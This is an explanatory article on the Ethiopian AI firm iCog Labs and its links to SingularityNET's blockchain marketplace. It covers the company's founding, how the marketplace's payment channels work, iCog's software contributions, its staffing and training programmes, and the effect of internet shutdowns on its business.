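# iCog Labs and SingularityNET: Ethiopian developers and the decentralized AI marketplace

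## How iCog Labs came to SingularityNET, and how the marketplace works

iCog Labs is an artificial intelligence company in Addis Ababa, the capital of Ethiopia. Getnet Aseffa, an Ethiopian computer scientist, and Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, founded it in 2013 to do research and to write software for customers abroad. Four years later Goertzel launched SingularityNET, an online marketplace where developers sell the use of AI programs and buyers pay in a digital currency. Its listings and payments sit on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner can rewrite it. iCog's programmers worked on the project, and its backers said it would let people in poor countries help build advanced AI and earn money from it.

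Much of the record comes from iCog Labs and SingularityNET themselves, though journalists have independently described iCog's founding and early business. The account of how a sale works is based on SingularityNET's technical documents, which accompany published code that outsiders can inspect.

### The founding of iCog

The company grew out of an invitation that Goertzel describes in *Four Days at the Frontiers of Ethiopian Futurism* (2012). Getnet had become interested in the Singularity, the idea that machine intelligence and other technologies will soon advance so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. His seminars on such subjects drew around 700 people each. A contact at the website KurzweilAI introduced him to Goertzel, and Getnet asked Goertzel to help plan Ethiopia's first AI research laboratory. Goertzel visited the country for four days in September 2012, on his way from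 Washington to Hong Kong. He gave a seminar at Addis Ababa University and met developers and university administrators.

He came away thinking that Ethiopia had capable programmers but too little work for them. Programmers earned perhaps $100 to $200 a month, and he thought the time was right for an outsourcing industry. But there were clear obstacles. His hotel's internet connection was the slowest he had used in years, and the university listed AI courses that none of its staff had the expertise to teach. A $5 electronic part could cost $100 to ship from abroad, though software needed no shipping.

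iCog opened with $50,000 and four programmers, according to Undark's *In Artificial Intelligence, Young Ethiopians Eye a Fertile Future*, a piece of independent reporting from the company's offices. (iCog and Undark both give 2013 as the founding year; Worth's *Artificial intelligence catches fire in Ethiopia* gives 2012, the year of Goertzel's visit.) Its first name was Addis AI Lab. Under that name it appears in a November 2013 magazine article by Tseagye, *Artificial Intelligence In Addis*, which counted five research projects and one small commercial one. The research came from OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source software for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Goertzel's project had outsourced the work to the laboratory, and Goertzel supervised it. He was thus a founder of the firm and, through OpenCog,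 also one of its first customers.

iCog then attracted paying clients, nearly all of them foreign. Worth found 25 engineers writing software for humanoid robots at Hanson Robotics, for automated pill dispensers at a Chinese company, and for two Californian companies that studied the genetics of ageing. Undark later reported that Huawei and Hershey Foods were also clients and that the team had grown twentyfold in five years. It was still a small business. A 2015 report by the French journalist Emeline Wuilbercq, in Karas-Delcourt's translation, put turnover at almost €140,000 a year. If that figure and Worth's headcount date from about the same time, iCog took in less than €6,000 a year per engineer. The developers lost hundreds of lines of code to power cuts until they learned to save almost every minute, and the company kept its servers in Germany. It received no money from the Ethiopian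 state. iCog therefore depended heavily on its foreign contacts, and Goertzel was the most important of them.

### The launch of SingularityNET and iCog's place in it

In 2017 Goertzel and David Hanson, the founder of Hanson Robotics, announced SingularityNET. iCog already had close ties to both men, and its programmers had written part of the software for Sophia, Hanson's best-known robot. Bitcoin Magazine's *Creating a Blockchain-Based Network of Interoperable Artificial Intelligences* described the plan shortly before the public sale of tokens. AI programs were mostly narrow and did not work together, so the project would give them a common market in which one program could pay another for a service. For example, a program that summarizes foreign films might buy speech recognition from one developer and translation from another. Goertzel hoped that AGI would eventually emerge from many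 such programs working together. The nearer-term aim was a profitable business with corporate customers.

Sources mostly agree on who founded SingularityNET. The Innovator (2017) named Goertzel, Hanson and Simone Giacomelli, a blockchain specialist at the Italian firm Vulpem Ventures, as co-founders. SingularityNET's own "About" page lists only Goertzel and Hanson as the founding team. The *SingularityNET* entry in Built on Cardano, a directory of blockchain projects, names the OpenCog Foundation, Hanson Robotics and Vulpem among the organizations that set up the SingularityNET Foundation, which builds and supervises the network.

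iCog's standing is harder to pin down. In September 2018 the company described itself as "a core participant" in the platform, in Africanews' *Ethiopia aims to become Africa's artificial intelligence (AI) giant* (2018). iCog Labs now lists SingularityNET on its website as a partner. From the other side, SingularityNET counted Ethiopia among ten countries where its developers worked, as Crowdfund Insider's *SingularityNET Announces Launch of Developer Portal* reported a few months after the Africanews interview. The second version of the project's white paper, by SingularityNET (2019), sets out planned work on OpenCog and on Sophia, two systems that iCog's staff had helped to build. Whether that paper or its 2017 predecessor gives iCog the formal title of founder, partner or contractor is not established. "Partner" has the best support, provided that nobody takes it to mean a partner at arm's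 length: Goertzel had co-founded one organization and ran the other. Money moved within the same circle too, since LittleSis, a database of ties between organizations, records SingularityNET as a major funder of OpenCog.

The token sale raised about $36 million, some seven hundred times iCog's starting capital. Goertzel had told Bitcoin Magazine that he wanted a "war chest" for competing with Google and Facebook. Token buyers were paying for a marketplace that had not yet been built. The full platform was planned for 2018, but the beta version opened on the Ethereum blockchain in February 2019, after two rounds of stress testing by volunteers, according to the press release in FF News' *SingularityNET launches BETA version of its pioneering AI marketplace*. A second beta came later that year. In an announcement reposted by The Bitcoin Street Journal, SingularityNET promised that customers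 would soon be able to pay through PayPal. Presumably, having to acquire a cryptocurrency first was deterring some of them.

### How a sale works

Ethereum runs small programs called smart contracts, which can hold money and release it under fixed rules. SingularityNET uses two of them. One is a registry of AI services that buyers can search by organization, name or tag, according to the notes to SingularityNET's contract code. The other holds the buyers' money.

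A developer first runs the AI service, such as a face recognizer, on their own computer or a rented one. They then publish a short description in the registry, listing the price per call, the internet address where buyers can reach the service and the digital wallet that receives payment. In front of the service they place a program called the daemon. SingularityNET's *snet-daemon* (2019) describes it as an adapter that receives every request first and passes on only those with a valid payment, so the service itself needs no code for blockchains or payments. The daemon is the most useful part of the design for a programmer who knows machine learning but has never used cryptocurrency.

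The buyer deposits tokens in the payment contract and opens a payment channel, which sets aside part of the deposit for one seller until an expiry date. With each call, the buyer's software sends a signed message authorizing the seller to take a stated total from the channel, but no tokens move until the seller makes a claim. The total covers the current call and all earlier calls since the last claim, so the seller needs to keep only the newest message. The daemon checks that the signature is genuine, that the total has risen by the price of the call, and that the channel holds enough to cover it.

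The seller can present the newest message to the contract and collect payment at any time before the expiry date. Each signed message also contains a counter, which the technical note *MultiPartyEscrow contract* calls a nonce. The contract raises the counter by one at every claim, which invalidates all older messages and prevents the seller from cashing the same message twice. The rest of the deposit can go back to the buyer or stay in the channel for further calls.

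The following example uses invented figures: a deposit of 10 tokens, and 40 calls at 0.1 token each.

| Step | Total the buyer has signed for | What happens to the tokens | Blockchain transaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer deposits 10 tokens | none | 10 enter the contract | Yes |
| Buyer opens a channel | none | 10 set aside for this seller | Yes |
| Call 1 | 0.1 | Nothing moves | No |
| Call 2 | 0.2 | Nothing moves | No |
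| Call 40 | 4.0 | Nothing moves | No |
| Developer makes one claim | 4.0 | 4 go to the developer, 6 remain | Yes |

Every blockchain transaction incurs a fee, whatever the size of the payment. Suppose the fee is $0.50 and a token is worth $1 (both figures again invented). Forty separate payments would cost $20 in fees to settle $4 of sales. The channel needs only three transactions, so the fees come to $1.50. That is still more than a third of the sale, but with 400 calls and a deposit large enough to cover them, the same three fees would be less than 4 percent of $40. In practice a contract operation tends to cost more than a plain transfer, but the number of fees stays at three however many calls the buyer makes. The channel also saves time, because the service can answer without waiting for the blockchain to confirm a payment. SingularityNET's *Front to back example of MPE payment system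 (Example1)* walks through the same procedure on a test network, with a channel of 42 tokens and a toy service that adds and multiplies numbers for 0.1 token a call.

The arrangement limits what either side can lose. A seller who takes a signed message and returns nothing cheats the buyer of the price of one call, and the buyer can then stop using the service. If the seller disappears, the buyer recovers the unclaimed tokens after the expiry date. A seller who fails to claim by then can lose everything earned since the last claim, which is a real risk for a small developer with an unreliable connection. The contract checks only signatures and amounts, so a face recognition service can collect its fee even if it gets every face wrong.

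### Which parts are decentralized

Kersic and Turkanovic (2024), in *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence*, explain that "decentralized" has come to describe networks with no central governance and no single point of failure. SingularityNET's registry and payment contract come close to that standard. Both run on Ethereum, where a buyer can find and pay for a service without the foundation handling the money.

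Each AI service runs on its developer's own server and goes offline if that server does, unless the developer has paid for a second copy elsewhere. Most newcomers will also look for services on the marketplace website rather than in the registry, and the website draws on an index that SingularityNET describes as "a curated set of Services". A developer left off the website can still sell to buyers who use the command-line tools, but those buyers have to know where to look. The foundation pays for much of the development. According to Built on Cardano, token holders make most of the major decisions, while the foundation provides stewardship and day-to-day management, and a fuller handover is hoped for later. Goertzel is the foundation's chief executive and sits on its board.

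The blockchain lets a programmer in Addis Ababa get paid without relying on a company that could refuse to process the payments. It doesn't lower the cost of a server, and it does little to help the programmer get noticed.

### The marketplace and the token in late 2026

The marketplace still exists. The Grid, a directory of blockchain projects, listed the platform as live in July 2026, and Ecosyste.ms' *singnet/snet-daemon* records a change to the daemon's code on 1 March 2026. Alchemy's *SingularityNET* shows that the project is also expanding into other businesses, including its own blockchain and graphics processor rental.

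None of this measures how many people buy on the marketplace. Kersic and Turkanovic, who reviewed 71 studies, wrote in 2024 that no decentralized AI network had yet been widely adopted. CoinClear, an anonymous site that rates cryptocurrencies, says use of SingularityNET's marketplace has grown slowly since 2019. That is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the review.

SingularityNET's token has changed more than its marketplace has. Its ticker was first AGI and later AGIX. In 2024 SingularityNET joined two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, which planned to merge their three currencies into one named ASI. CoinDesk reported that AGIX holders would get 0.43335 of the new token for each old one. The merged currency used Fetch.ai's existing ticker, FET, as a stopgap. According to Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence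 Alliance (ASI)*, the change of ticker to ASI was still incomplete in mid-2026, and InsideBitcoins' *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (FET) Price, Chart & Market Cap* still listed the token as FET in late November. Ocean Protocol fell out with its partners in October 2025 in a dispute over tokens that headlines on Invezz valued at $120 million.

Buyers on the marketplace now pay in FET. Holders of the old token, AGIX, can still convert it, but trading in it has almost stopped. Around November 2026, CoinMarketCap listed a market value of $718 million for AGIX, but that figure means little because the daily trading volume was zero.

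## What iCog's developers built for the platform and its spin-offs

Public evidence indicates that iCog's programmers worked on OpenCog, Goertzel's AGI software, and on part of the software for the Sophia robot. They later worked for several of SingularityNET's spin-offs, the separate projects that grew out of it. In 2018, Getnet called iCog "a core participant" in SingularityNET and told Africanews that the company was building the platform, a broader claim than the public evidence supports. It remains unclear whether iCog's programmers wrote any of the services on the marketplace or any of the code that handles sales.

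### Services for the marketplace

Gene annotation is the best-documented early service. Biologists often finish an experiment with a list of unusually active genes and then have to find out what those genes do. The service takes the list and returns known facts about each gene.

*Importing data into the BioAtomspace*, a technical guide from about spring 2020, explains that the facts come from public biology databases. Scripts copy them into an Atomspace, OpenCog's store of knowledge, which holds facts as a web of linked items. If a buyer submits the gene IGF1, the service finds it in the web and follows links to the gene's full name (insulin-like growth factor I), the protein it produces, and the biological processes it takes part in, such as the release of substances from blood platelets. The service then returns that part of the web. A biologist who submits a longer list can see which of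 the genes share a process.

The available sources credit this service to another company. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *SingularityNET releases V2 Beta of decentralized AI marketplace* says that SingularityNET produced the upgraded version with Mozi AI Health. The code is in MOZI-AI's GitHub account, which lists no public members. OpenCog's *AGI-Bio* also describes MOZI's code as an extension of OpenCog's biology tools into SingularityNET services. iCog's staff may well have contributed, since they knew OpenCog and had written genetics software for Californian clients, but this is unproven.

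It is also unclear how many people paid for the service. Users didn't have to, because the guide explains how to run it on their own computers.

There is less evidence that iCog built the topic-analysis service, which takes a collection of documents and returns each topic it finds as a list of words. A batch of Ethiopian news stories might produce one list containing "rain", "harvest" and "drought" and another containing "vote", "party" and "parliament". kandi's *topic-analysis*, an automated summary of the code, lists SingularityNET's GitHub account as the owner but does not identify the programmers. It counted four stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) and seven copies made by other users, so few outside developers seem to have taken an interest. It is equally unproven that iCog wrote the marketplace's network-analysis service.

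### The Sophia robot

Sophia, Hanson Robotics' humanoid robot, holds conversations and can form about 60 facial expressions. Goertzel led the software team as the firm's chief scientist, according to TWIML's *Ben Goertzel*. Getnet told Africanews that iCog contributed to the robot's emotions and expressions. *Futurists in Ethiopia Betting on AI*, a 2018 report from iCog's office, also says that part of the software was developed in Addis Ababa. The writer saw an earlier prototype of Sophia there, which is good evidence that the staff worked on the robot directly. Neither report says how much of the work iCog did.

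Sophia visited Addis Ababa in the summer of 2018 and met Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed at the National Palace. "Your friends taught me a little Amharic," the robot told him, according to Almost Emerging's *These Tools Not Only Have The Power To Disrupt*. In January 2026 Addis Fortune went further, saying the robot could speak Amharic "with a sense of humour". Neither account explains how the Amharic worked, so "a little" is the safer description. Reciting prepared lines takes only a text and a suitable synthetic voice, whereas a conversation also requires software that recognizes spoken Amharic and composes replies.

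By then AI researchers had objected to how Sophia was presented to the public. Quartz reported in November 2017 that experts who had looked at Sophia's open-source code considered the robot a chatbot with a face. In January 2018 Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, dismissed Sophia on Twitter as a sham and criticized journalists for playing along. Goertzel answered that he had never pretended the robot was close to human intelligence. He had earlier told The Verge that it was not ideal for people to think it was. But he argued that a smiling robot face, unlike a lecture on probabilistic logic, could persuade the public that AGI was possible.

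Goertzel concedes the technical point in this reply. His defense of the publicity is weaker, because he counted it as a benefit that people wrongly concluded from a chatbot that AGI is near. The criticism applies less to iCog's stated share of the work. Making a mechanical face move convincingly is a real engineering problem, and the critics were objecting to claims about the robot's intelligence.

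In its 2019 white paper, SingularityNET planned to sell robot dialogue and face recognition as services on the marketplace. The launch announcement for the first beta, which Finyear carried, listed image and emotion recognition among the services, though it is unclear whether either used code written for Sophia. By 2024 OpenCog had listed its own Sophia code as abandoned. Hanson Robotics may have kept its own version, but outside developers could no longer expect anyone to maintain the public one.

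### NuNet, Rejuve and Mindplex

NuNet is a network where people rent out the spare computing power of their idle laptops and phones to customers with computing jobs. Addis Fortune reported, after interviewing iCog's product manager, Hiruy Tsegaye, that iCog built a system for NuNet that finds the idle devices, partly by their location. This is the clearest statement that iCog built something for a spin-off, though the newspaper was probably relying on Hiruy's account.

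iCog is unlikely to have built the whole network. NuNet lists eight core development engineers of its own. It also gives the network's status as "live" in March 2026, while another of its pages, *The Self-Organizing Network*, which carries no date, tells device owners that the network is not yet public. The second page may simply be out of date. Either way, the number of people who have earned money from a spare laptop or phone is unknown. Addis Fortune mentions more than a billion smartphones and half a billion laptops, but those are the devices that exist in the world, not the ones that have joined.

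Rejuve looks for ways to slow ageing. iCog Labs lists Rejuve.Bio among its products and describes it as a platform that connects scattered biological data and suggests hypotheses for researchers to test. The method resembles gene annotation, but once the software has linked a gene to a process and the process to a disease, it can also propose that the gene affects the disease. OpenCog confirms that Rejuve.Bio used its genomics code, which MOZI also used. The evidence for iCog's part in Rejuve is the company's own statement, which doesn't separate its work from that of Rejuve's other developers.

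Mindplex is an online magazine and social platform where, according to iCog, AI agents read, write and cite their sources. In the CV *AI Founder Portfolio*, Hailealem describes building software for the platform's reputation service as an iCog intern from August 2025. CVs are weak evidence of how important the work was, but this one specifies the employer, date and task, and it agrees with iCog's own list. The CV gives no figures for Mindplex's users.

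Addis Fortune describes two more iCog projects without naming a client. One checks factual claims, rates sources and follows how information spreads. The other tracks people's movements and meals to predict illness. The first would suit Mindplex and the second Rejuve, but either could just as well be for another client.

iCog also lists Qwestor, a research assistant that plans a search, retrieves evidence and reasons over what it finds. Qwestor may belong to iCog itself, since the website appears to send visitors to outside sites for Rejuve.Bio and Mindplex but not for Qwestor. Yet in January 2026 Hiruy said that iCog had no product of its own. Perhaps Qwestor came later, or perhaps he did not count it as finished.

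### Current research on Hyperon

Hyperon is a mostly new version of OpenCog. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes its design and its connection to SingularityNET's decentralized infrastructure. Programmers write for it in a language called MeTTa. iCog publishes its Hyperon code under its own name, so it is much clearer what iCog wrote here than on the marketplace.

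**MOSES** learns short programs from data. It takes a program that works fairly well, makes random changes to it, keeps the versions that fit the data better, and repeats. Given genetic data from people with and without cancer, it might find a rule such as "gene A is active and gene B is not". A doctor can read that rule, unlike the inner workings of most neural networks.

Programmers in Addis Ababa have worked on MOSES since at least February 2018. In *Atomspace-MOSES*, a discussion on OpenCog's mailing list, Goertzel (2018) proposed moving MOSES into the Atomspace and splitting the work between a group in St. Petersburg and "Kasim and Yidne's team in Addis Ababa". The team was very probably iCog's, because the 2020 AGI conference proceedings (eds. Goertzel, Panov et al., 2020) list Kasim Ebrahim under iCog.

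Linas Vepstas, another OpenCog developer, objected that he could see no sign of this work on GitHub. Goertzel then pointed him to a personal copy of the code belonging to Yidnekachew Wondimu, the "Yidne" of the proposal. Yidnekachew had only one rule working, of the kind that shortens "not not A" to "A". Goertzel said most of the effort had gone into learning to modify OpenCog's tools. The exchange suggests that public records may understate iCog's contribution, since its programmers may also have kept work for the marketplace in personal copies.

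Vepstas also had a technical objection. MOSES spends most of its time testing candidate programs, and earlier developers had worked hard to make those tests fast. Goertzel accepted that MOSES would run more slowly in the Atomspace, but he wanted to look for patterns across the successful programs and use them to guide the search. He thought this was worth the slowdown for problems in which each test is already slow for other reasons, such as handling large amounts of outside data.

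The 2018 plan did not get very far, and by 2024 OpenCog listed the Atomspace version among projects that "haven't taken off yet". iCog has since rewritten it in MeTTa as *metta-moses*. Speed is still a concern. Yohanes reports in *Natnael Yohanes Resume* that storing results for reuse cut a run from two minutes to 34 seconds at iCog in 2025. The CV calls this a fourfold gain, but it is closer to three and a half. iCog Labs' *MOSES-MORK* describes a further version for a faster form of the Atomspace. Each step would touch only the part of the web that it changes, so the work could be spread over many machines. The project has three contributors and no releases.

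The older MOSES program has had commercial users in medicine and finance, according to iCog. No outside users are known for iCog's versions.

**OpenPsi** chooses what a robot or software agent should do next. It represents needs, such as a robot's need to recharge, and favors actions that would meet the most pressing one. The design follows German psychologist Dietrich Dörner's theory of motivation and emotion. The evidence for iCog's current work on it is a short description on the company's website, with no mention of users.

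**The pattern miner** searches an Atomspace for combinations of facts that are both common and surprising. It measures surprise by comparing how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if its parts were unrelated. Suppose 40 percent of the patients in a database take a certain drug and 30 percent have a certain rash. If the two were unrelated, about 12 percent would have both (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12). If 25 percent have both, the miner should flag the combination. Larger combinations can be divided into parts in several ways, so the miner calculates an estimate for each division and measures how far the actual frequency falls outside the range of those estimates.

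iCog Labs' *Hyperon Pattern Miner* carries over an older OpenCog program and keeps its basic method. One half finds common patterns and the other scores surprise, but iCog has not yet joined them, so a user has to run each half separately. It is unfinished research software, and like MOSES-MORK it has had no release.

### Open-market sales or contract work

There is no record of iCog selling a service on the marketplace under its own name. Its staff worked on a way for NuNet to find idle devices and on a reputation service for Mindplex, and both projects look like contract work. iCog describes its business similarly on Ethiojobs, a recruitment site, where it offers custom software alongside its AI research.

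Most of iCog's customers in this part of its business had a connection to Goertzel. He leads SingularityNET and the OpenCog Foundation, co-founded NuNet, is chief scientist of Rejuve and was chief scientist of Hanson Robotics. Mindplex also began within SingularityNET. iCog did have clients outside this circle, such as Huawei and Hershey. But because iCog already knew Goertzel, its work around SingularityNET is poor evidence that an unknown programmer in Ethiopia could find buyers through the marketplace.

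The contracts are not public. They might show whether iCog kept any rights to the code, received tokens, or earned a share when others sold a service its staff had helped write. Without such a share, iCog's earnings from a service would not depend on its sales. Because the marketplace showed so little sign of customers, a fixed fee may have been the better deal.

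## SingularityNET's presence in Ethiopia: jobs, training and working conditions

SingularityNET reached Ethiopia mainly through iCog Labs, mostly as a source of contract work. It has no publicly known office, payroll or training budget in the country. iCog taught many more people than it employed, but the named sponsors of that teaching were the US Embassy, Japan's aid agency and Huawei, and iCog added some of its own profits.

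### What SingularityNET paid for

iCog's boldest statement about its role appears in Ethiojobs' *About iCog*, a company profile on a recruitment site from about 2018. There iCog described itself as "in charge of developing" SingularityNET, together with engineers in Russia, Hong Kong and other countries. The profile lists SingularityNET as one of about ten projects, alongside a customer-service chatbot for the Canadian retailer BuildDirect and a music recommender for a Sony subsidiary. It also lists a genetic analysis tool called MOZI, built for a client in Hong Kong. That makes it likelier that iCog had a hand in the marketplace's gene annotation service.

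By contrast, the 2018 and 2019 job advertisements for programmers in iCog Labs' *Current Vacancies* (2019) describe mostly OpenCog work, done by email and video with colleagues in the United States and Hong Kong. They mention neither SingularityNET nor blockchains, and they give the salary only as "negotiable". SingularityNET may still have paid for some of these posts, since it funded OpenCog.

At least one Ethiopian rose to run a spin-off, Mindplex, which names Hruy Tsegaye as its chief executive and co-founder. He is also the iCog product manager whose name Addis Fortune spells "Hiruy". Mindplex calls his other employer "SingularityNET's iCog Labs", which suggests ownership, but iCog lists SingularityNET as a partner.

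SingularityNET may also have indirectly funded education in Ethiopia. In 2020 Almost Emerging reported that iCog spent its profits on education and on support for new businesses. If iCog profited from its SingularityNET contracts, part of that money presumably went to the same purposes, but neither organization has published the amounts.

### iCog's headcount

| Date | Figure | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
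| 2013 | 4 | Programmers |
| About 2018 | 21, plus more than 30 | Full-time programmers and engineers, plus part-time juniors |
| 2020 | More than 100 | Programmers |
| Peak, before the pandemic | 154 | Employees |
| January 2026 | 55 | Employees |
| Late 2026 | "200+" | "Experts" |

Early figures for iCog's staff size differ. Undark reported twentyfold growth by May 2018, which implies around 80 people, while iCog's own profile from about the same time gives a little over 50. Interns or staff hired for events could account for the difference.

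iCog's staff fell by nearly two-thirds, from a peak of 154 employees to 55, according to Addis Fortune, which interviewed Hruy for its January 2026 article. The number of freelancers had halved, and four projects remained active. The newspaper blames the decline on the pandemic, which made remote work and short contracts normal. That change outlasted the pandemic and made it harder for companies like iCog to keep their clients. Foreign firms used to hiring remotely have less need of an office in Addis Ababa to find workers for them.

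Yet in late 2026 iCog Labs advertised "200+" experts, with locations in Dubai and Addis Ababa. This could be consistent with the figure of 55 employees, because "experts" could include freelancers, interns, staff in Dubai or people at related organizations. Some may work for iCog's training affiliate, whose founder, Betelhem Dessie, leads a team of 60, according to MWC Barcelona's *Betelhem Dessie*. Adding that team to the 55 employees gives only 115, so at least 85 people would have to come from elsewhere. iCog may also have hired quickly during 2026. The figure of 55 is the better guide to how many jobs the company provides, because it counts employees and a company has little reason to understate its size to a newspaper.

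### Internships and university agreements

iCog's requirements for permanent programmers became stricter as it grew. In 2016 it considered previous experience desirable but not essential. From 2017 it asked for five years' experience from applicants with a first degree, or two from those with a master's. That excluded new graduates, who could still come in as interns.

iCog's *We Accept Applications Anytime of the Year* lists shortlisting, an interview and a technical test, and requires a grade average of at least 2.5. The fields include AI, robotics, bioinformatics and blockchain. A more recent notice, GeezJobs' *AI Internship Program at ICog Labs*, also admits self-taught applicants. It requires at least ten hours a week in person and offers strong candidates a chance of a full-time job, but does not mention pay. The intern who worked on Mindplex's reputation software in 2025 is the clearest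 example of this route leading to work for a SingularityNET spin-off.

iCog had agreements with 24 Ethiopian public universities in about 2018 and later claimed more than 36 partner universities. Those are counts of institutions. iCog hasn't published how many interns it took or how many it hired.

The universities also competed in iCog's robot soccer cup. Teams of three humanoid robots played without remote control, so the students had to write software that let each robot find the ball and decide what to do. iCog ran the workshops and the universities bought the robots, which may have kept some universities out. Only three of the four expected teams came to the fourth cup in August 2019, according to iCog's Heldana Michael in *iCog Labs Articles*. One team, from Bahir Dar University, was made up of high school students from the university's science centre.

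### The Solve IT competition

iCog Labs describes Solve IT as a ten-month national competition in which people aged 18 to 28 use technology to solve social problems. Entrants needed no qualifications. They received training and mentoring, competed in their own region and, if they won, went on to a final in Addis Ababa.

The first Solve IT competition covered nine cities and ended in September 2018 with a showcase of 31 projects, according to Pulse Nigeria's *U.S. Embassy showcases winning projects from Solve IT! Competition*. iCog Labs' *Official Solve IT Rules* lists the US State Department, the US Embassy, iCog and Humanity+ (an American nonprofit that promotes using technology to extend human abilities) as sponsors, but not SingularityNET.

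Japan's aid agency, JICA, joined Solve IT in 2019. More than 2,000 people in fifteen cities took part that year and 63 teams reached the final, according to the Embassy of Japan in Ethiopia's *Welcome reception for finalists of Solve It 2019* (2019). The winners, Melkamu Taddese and Memberu Zeleke, had built a 3D printer and received 100,000 birr, according to Addis Standard (2019). Few of the known projects had much to do with AI. The top three in the northern city of Mekelle were an online shop, an online psychotherapy service and a machine that sows, ploughs and sprays herbicide in one pass (JICA, *Solve IT 2019 in Mekelle*, 2019).

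The 2020 competition opened on 11 March, the day the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic. TechAfrica News' *Solve IT! 2020 competition encourage young Ethiopians to address community issues* (2020) lists two Ethiopian federal agencies among the competition's sponsors, so by then iCog had some of the state support that Getnet had complained of lacking in 2018. The competition returned in May 2023 with the US Embassy and Dashen Bank as partners. The organizers hoped to register more than 1,800 people in six cities and promised a million birr in seed money, according to Addis Fortune's *Tech Innovation Competition Comes to Life* (2023).

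These figures are counts of entrants and finalists and, for 2023, a target. The organizers do not appear to have published how many teams started a business or were still trading a few years later. Journalists who visited in 2018 saw one project, a self-driving tractor built by students at Mekelle University. It lurched and stopped, and the journalists judged it a long way from use on a farm. One of the students, Yonathan Amaniel, told Undark that developed countries make home assistants for comfort, while Ethiopians "need products to survive".

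Getnet's favourite success story is about a young man from Gambella, one of the poorest regions, who won a smartphone in a competition and taught himself programming from downloaded videos. He wrote an app that recorded where villagers kept cows, and arranged for a scooter driver to collect their surplus milk by the shortest route. Getnet called it "Uber of milk". The story comes from Getnet, the organizer, and doesn't include the young man's name or any sales figures.

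### Coding classes and the DigiTruck

The claim that iCog taught over 20,000 young Ethiopians also comes from Almost Emerging's 2020 profile. The figure covers after-school clubs and summer camps called Anyone Can Code, and counts people who learned "how to programme software and access the internet". It may therefore include children who had only brief lessons in using the internet.

About two years earlier, iCog itself had reported just over 1,500 high school students, including people who received weekly programming tips. Its academy for young children had taught a dozen and hoped to reach 120 a year. The total could have grown from 1,500 to 20,000 if the later courses were short and the classes large, but no breakdown by course or year supports this growth.

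Anyone Can Code later became a separate affiliate under Betelhem Dessie and now uses the name iCog, which makes it easy to confuse with iCog Labs. Its latest total comes from *AI in Ethiopia* (Humeau 2025), a study for the mobile industry association GSMA, where the affiliate describes itself as having "positively impacted" more than 36,000 people in 17 cities over eight years. This is a looser measure than the number of people taught, so the difference between the two totals does not show that 16,000 more people learned to code.

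The DigiTruck is better documented. It is a twelve-metre shipping container fitted out as a solar-powered classroom, with laptops, robot kits and 3D printers. Huawei supplied the truck and all its devices, according to Addis Fortune's *DigiTruck to Hit the Roads Reaching Nine Cities* (2022), and the affiliate ran it with the Ministry of Education. Fana Broadcasting Corporate's *Huawei Ethiopia inaugurates solar-powered portable coding, robotics lab* (2022) reported that a Huawei executive put the spending at more than $75,000 at the launch in November 2022. Neither report names SingularityNET as a sponsor, nor does Huawei's own account. If SingularityNET contributed, the amount is not public.

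The plan was to reach 3,500 students in the first round, 70 percent of them from public schools. Huawei's *Skills on Wheels* now puts the total trained at 4,674, mainly in coding and robotics. By that count, the initial spending was about $16 a student, excluding later costs for instructors and travel. In *Coding success*, two of the instructors, Rediet and Kalkidan, write that the truck had reached more than 600 girls in seven cities. Their student Ekram Tenkir adds that a female trainer inspired her most, because boys at school science competitions had mocked her. She went on to study geographic information systems, which combine mapping with data analysis. Her account is good evidence that the course mattered to her, but she wrote it alongside her instructors, and other students may have gained less.

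AAP's *Report Finds that Huawei DigiTruck Training Helps Boost Income, Employment and Entrepreneurship* describes a survey that tried to measure the results of training in Kenya. It covered 800 of the more than 4,000 people trained there over four years in 40-hour courses. Unless the survey also followed similar people who had not taken a course, it cannot show how much of any gain the training caused. No similar survey of trainees seems to exist for Ethiopia.

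### Internet shutdowns

On the morning of 11 June 2019, Getnet's office laptop would not connect to the internet. The authorities had shut down access across the country to stop students cheating in national exams. According to Quartz's *Ethiopia’s tech startups are ready to run the world*, Getnet said that he lost working hours and the trust of clients in Canada, Hong Kong, Japan and the United States because of the shutdown. The clients already doubted that Ethiopia was a place for high-tech work, and an office that went offline for days without warning seemed to confirm their doubts.

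Ethiopia had shut down the internet at least twice a year since 2015. NetBlocks, which monitors shutdowns, estimated the cost to the economy at more than $4.4 million a day. Staff at Apposit, another software company in Addis Ababa, had flown to Kenya during earlier shutdowns to get online. The outsourcing firm EQOS Global would not open a call centre or offer cloud services because it feared failing its clients. Dahir reported in *Ethiopia’s shutdowns, Facebook’s Libra in Africa, Ghana’s digital census* that Ethio Telecom, the state-run monopoly, apologized once service had returned. Three years later, CARD's *Business Trampled* (2022) found that policymakers were still giving too little attention to the harm that shutdowns did to start-ups and online workers.

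A shutdown would also take any AI service hosted in Addis Ababa off SingularityNET's marketplace. A rented server abroad would keep processing requests, but nobody in Ethiopia could repair it if it failed.

Even without a shutdown, the connection can be too poor for remote work. A freelancer told Addis Fortune that he had recorded speeds as low as 98 kilobits per second and that service was worst between 4 p.m. and midnight, which in summer is 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. in New York. He spent up to 3,000 birr a month on data, often as much as an average salary in the city.

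### Hiring and keeping programmers

Hruy blamed the universities for the shortage of skilled staff. In *The Business of Emerging Technologies in Ethiopia* (2018), his slides for a United Nations meeting in Geneva, he said that courses dated from the 1980s and 1990s and that most institutions had no laboratory and no links with industry. He acknowledged that the government was slowly changing the curriculum. His employer ran training programmes and had an interest in making this case, but in 2012 Goertzel had also found AI courses that nobody on the staff could teach. In 2025, Humeau reported a shortage of AI specialists, few specialized courses and a continuing brain drain, though iCog's training affiliate had helped with the research.

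Specialists can now leave the local market without emigrating. According to Addis Fortune, many contract directly with foreign firms, and freelance rates are about $25 an hour. At that rate, a freelancer earns $200 in eight hours, which was the top of the monthly pay range that Goertzel reported for programmers in 2012. Prices have risen since then, and few freelancers probably work a full week, since Hruy said that demand was low. But iCog still has to compete with that rate, and it can rarely train replacements because its work is so specialized.

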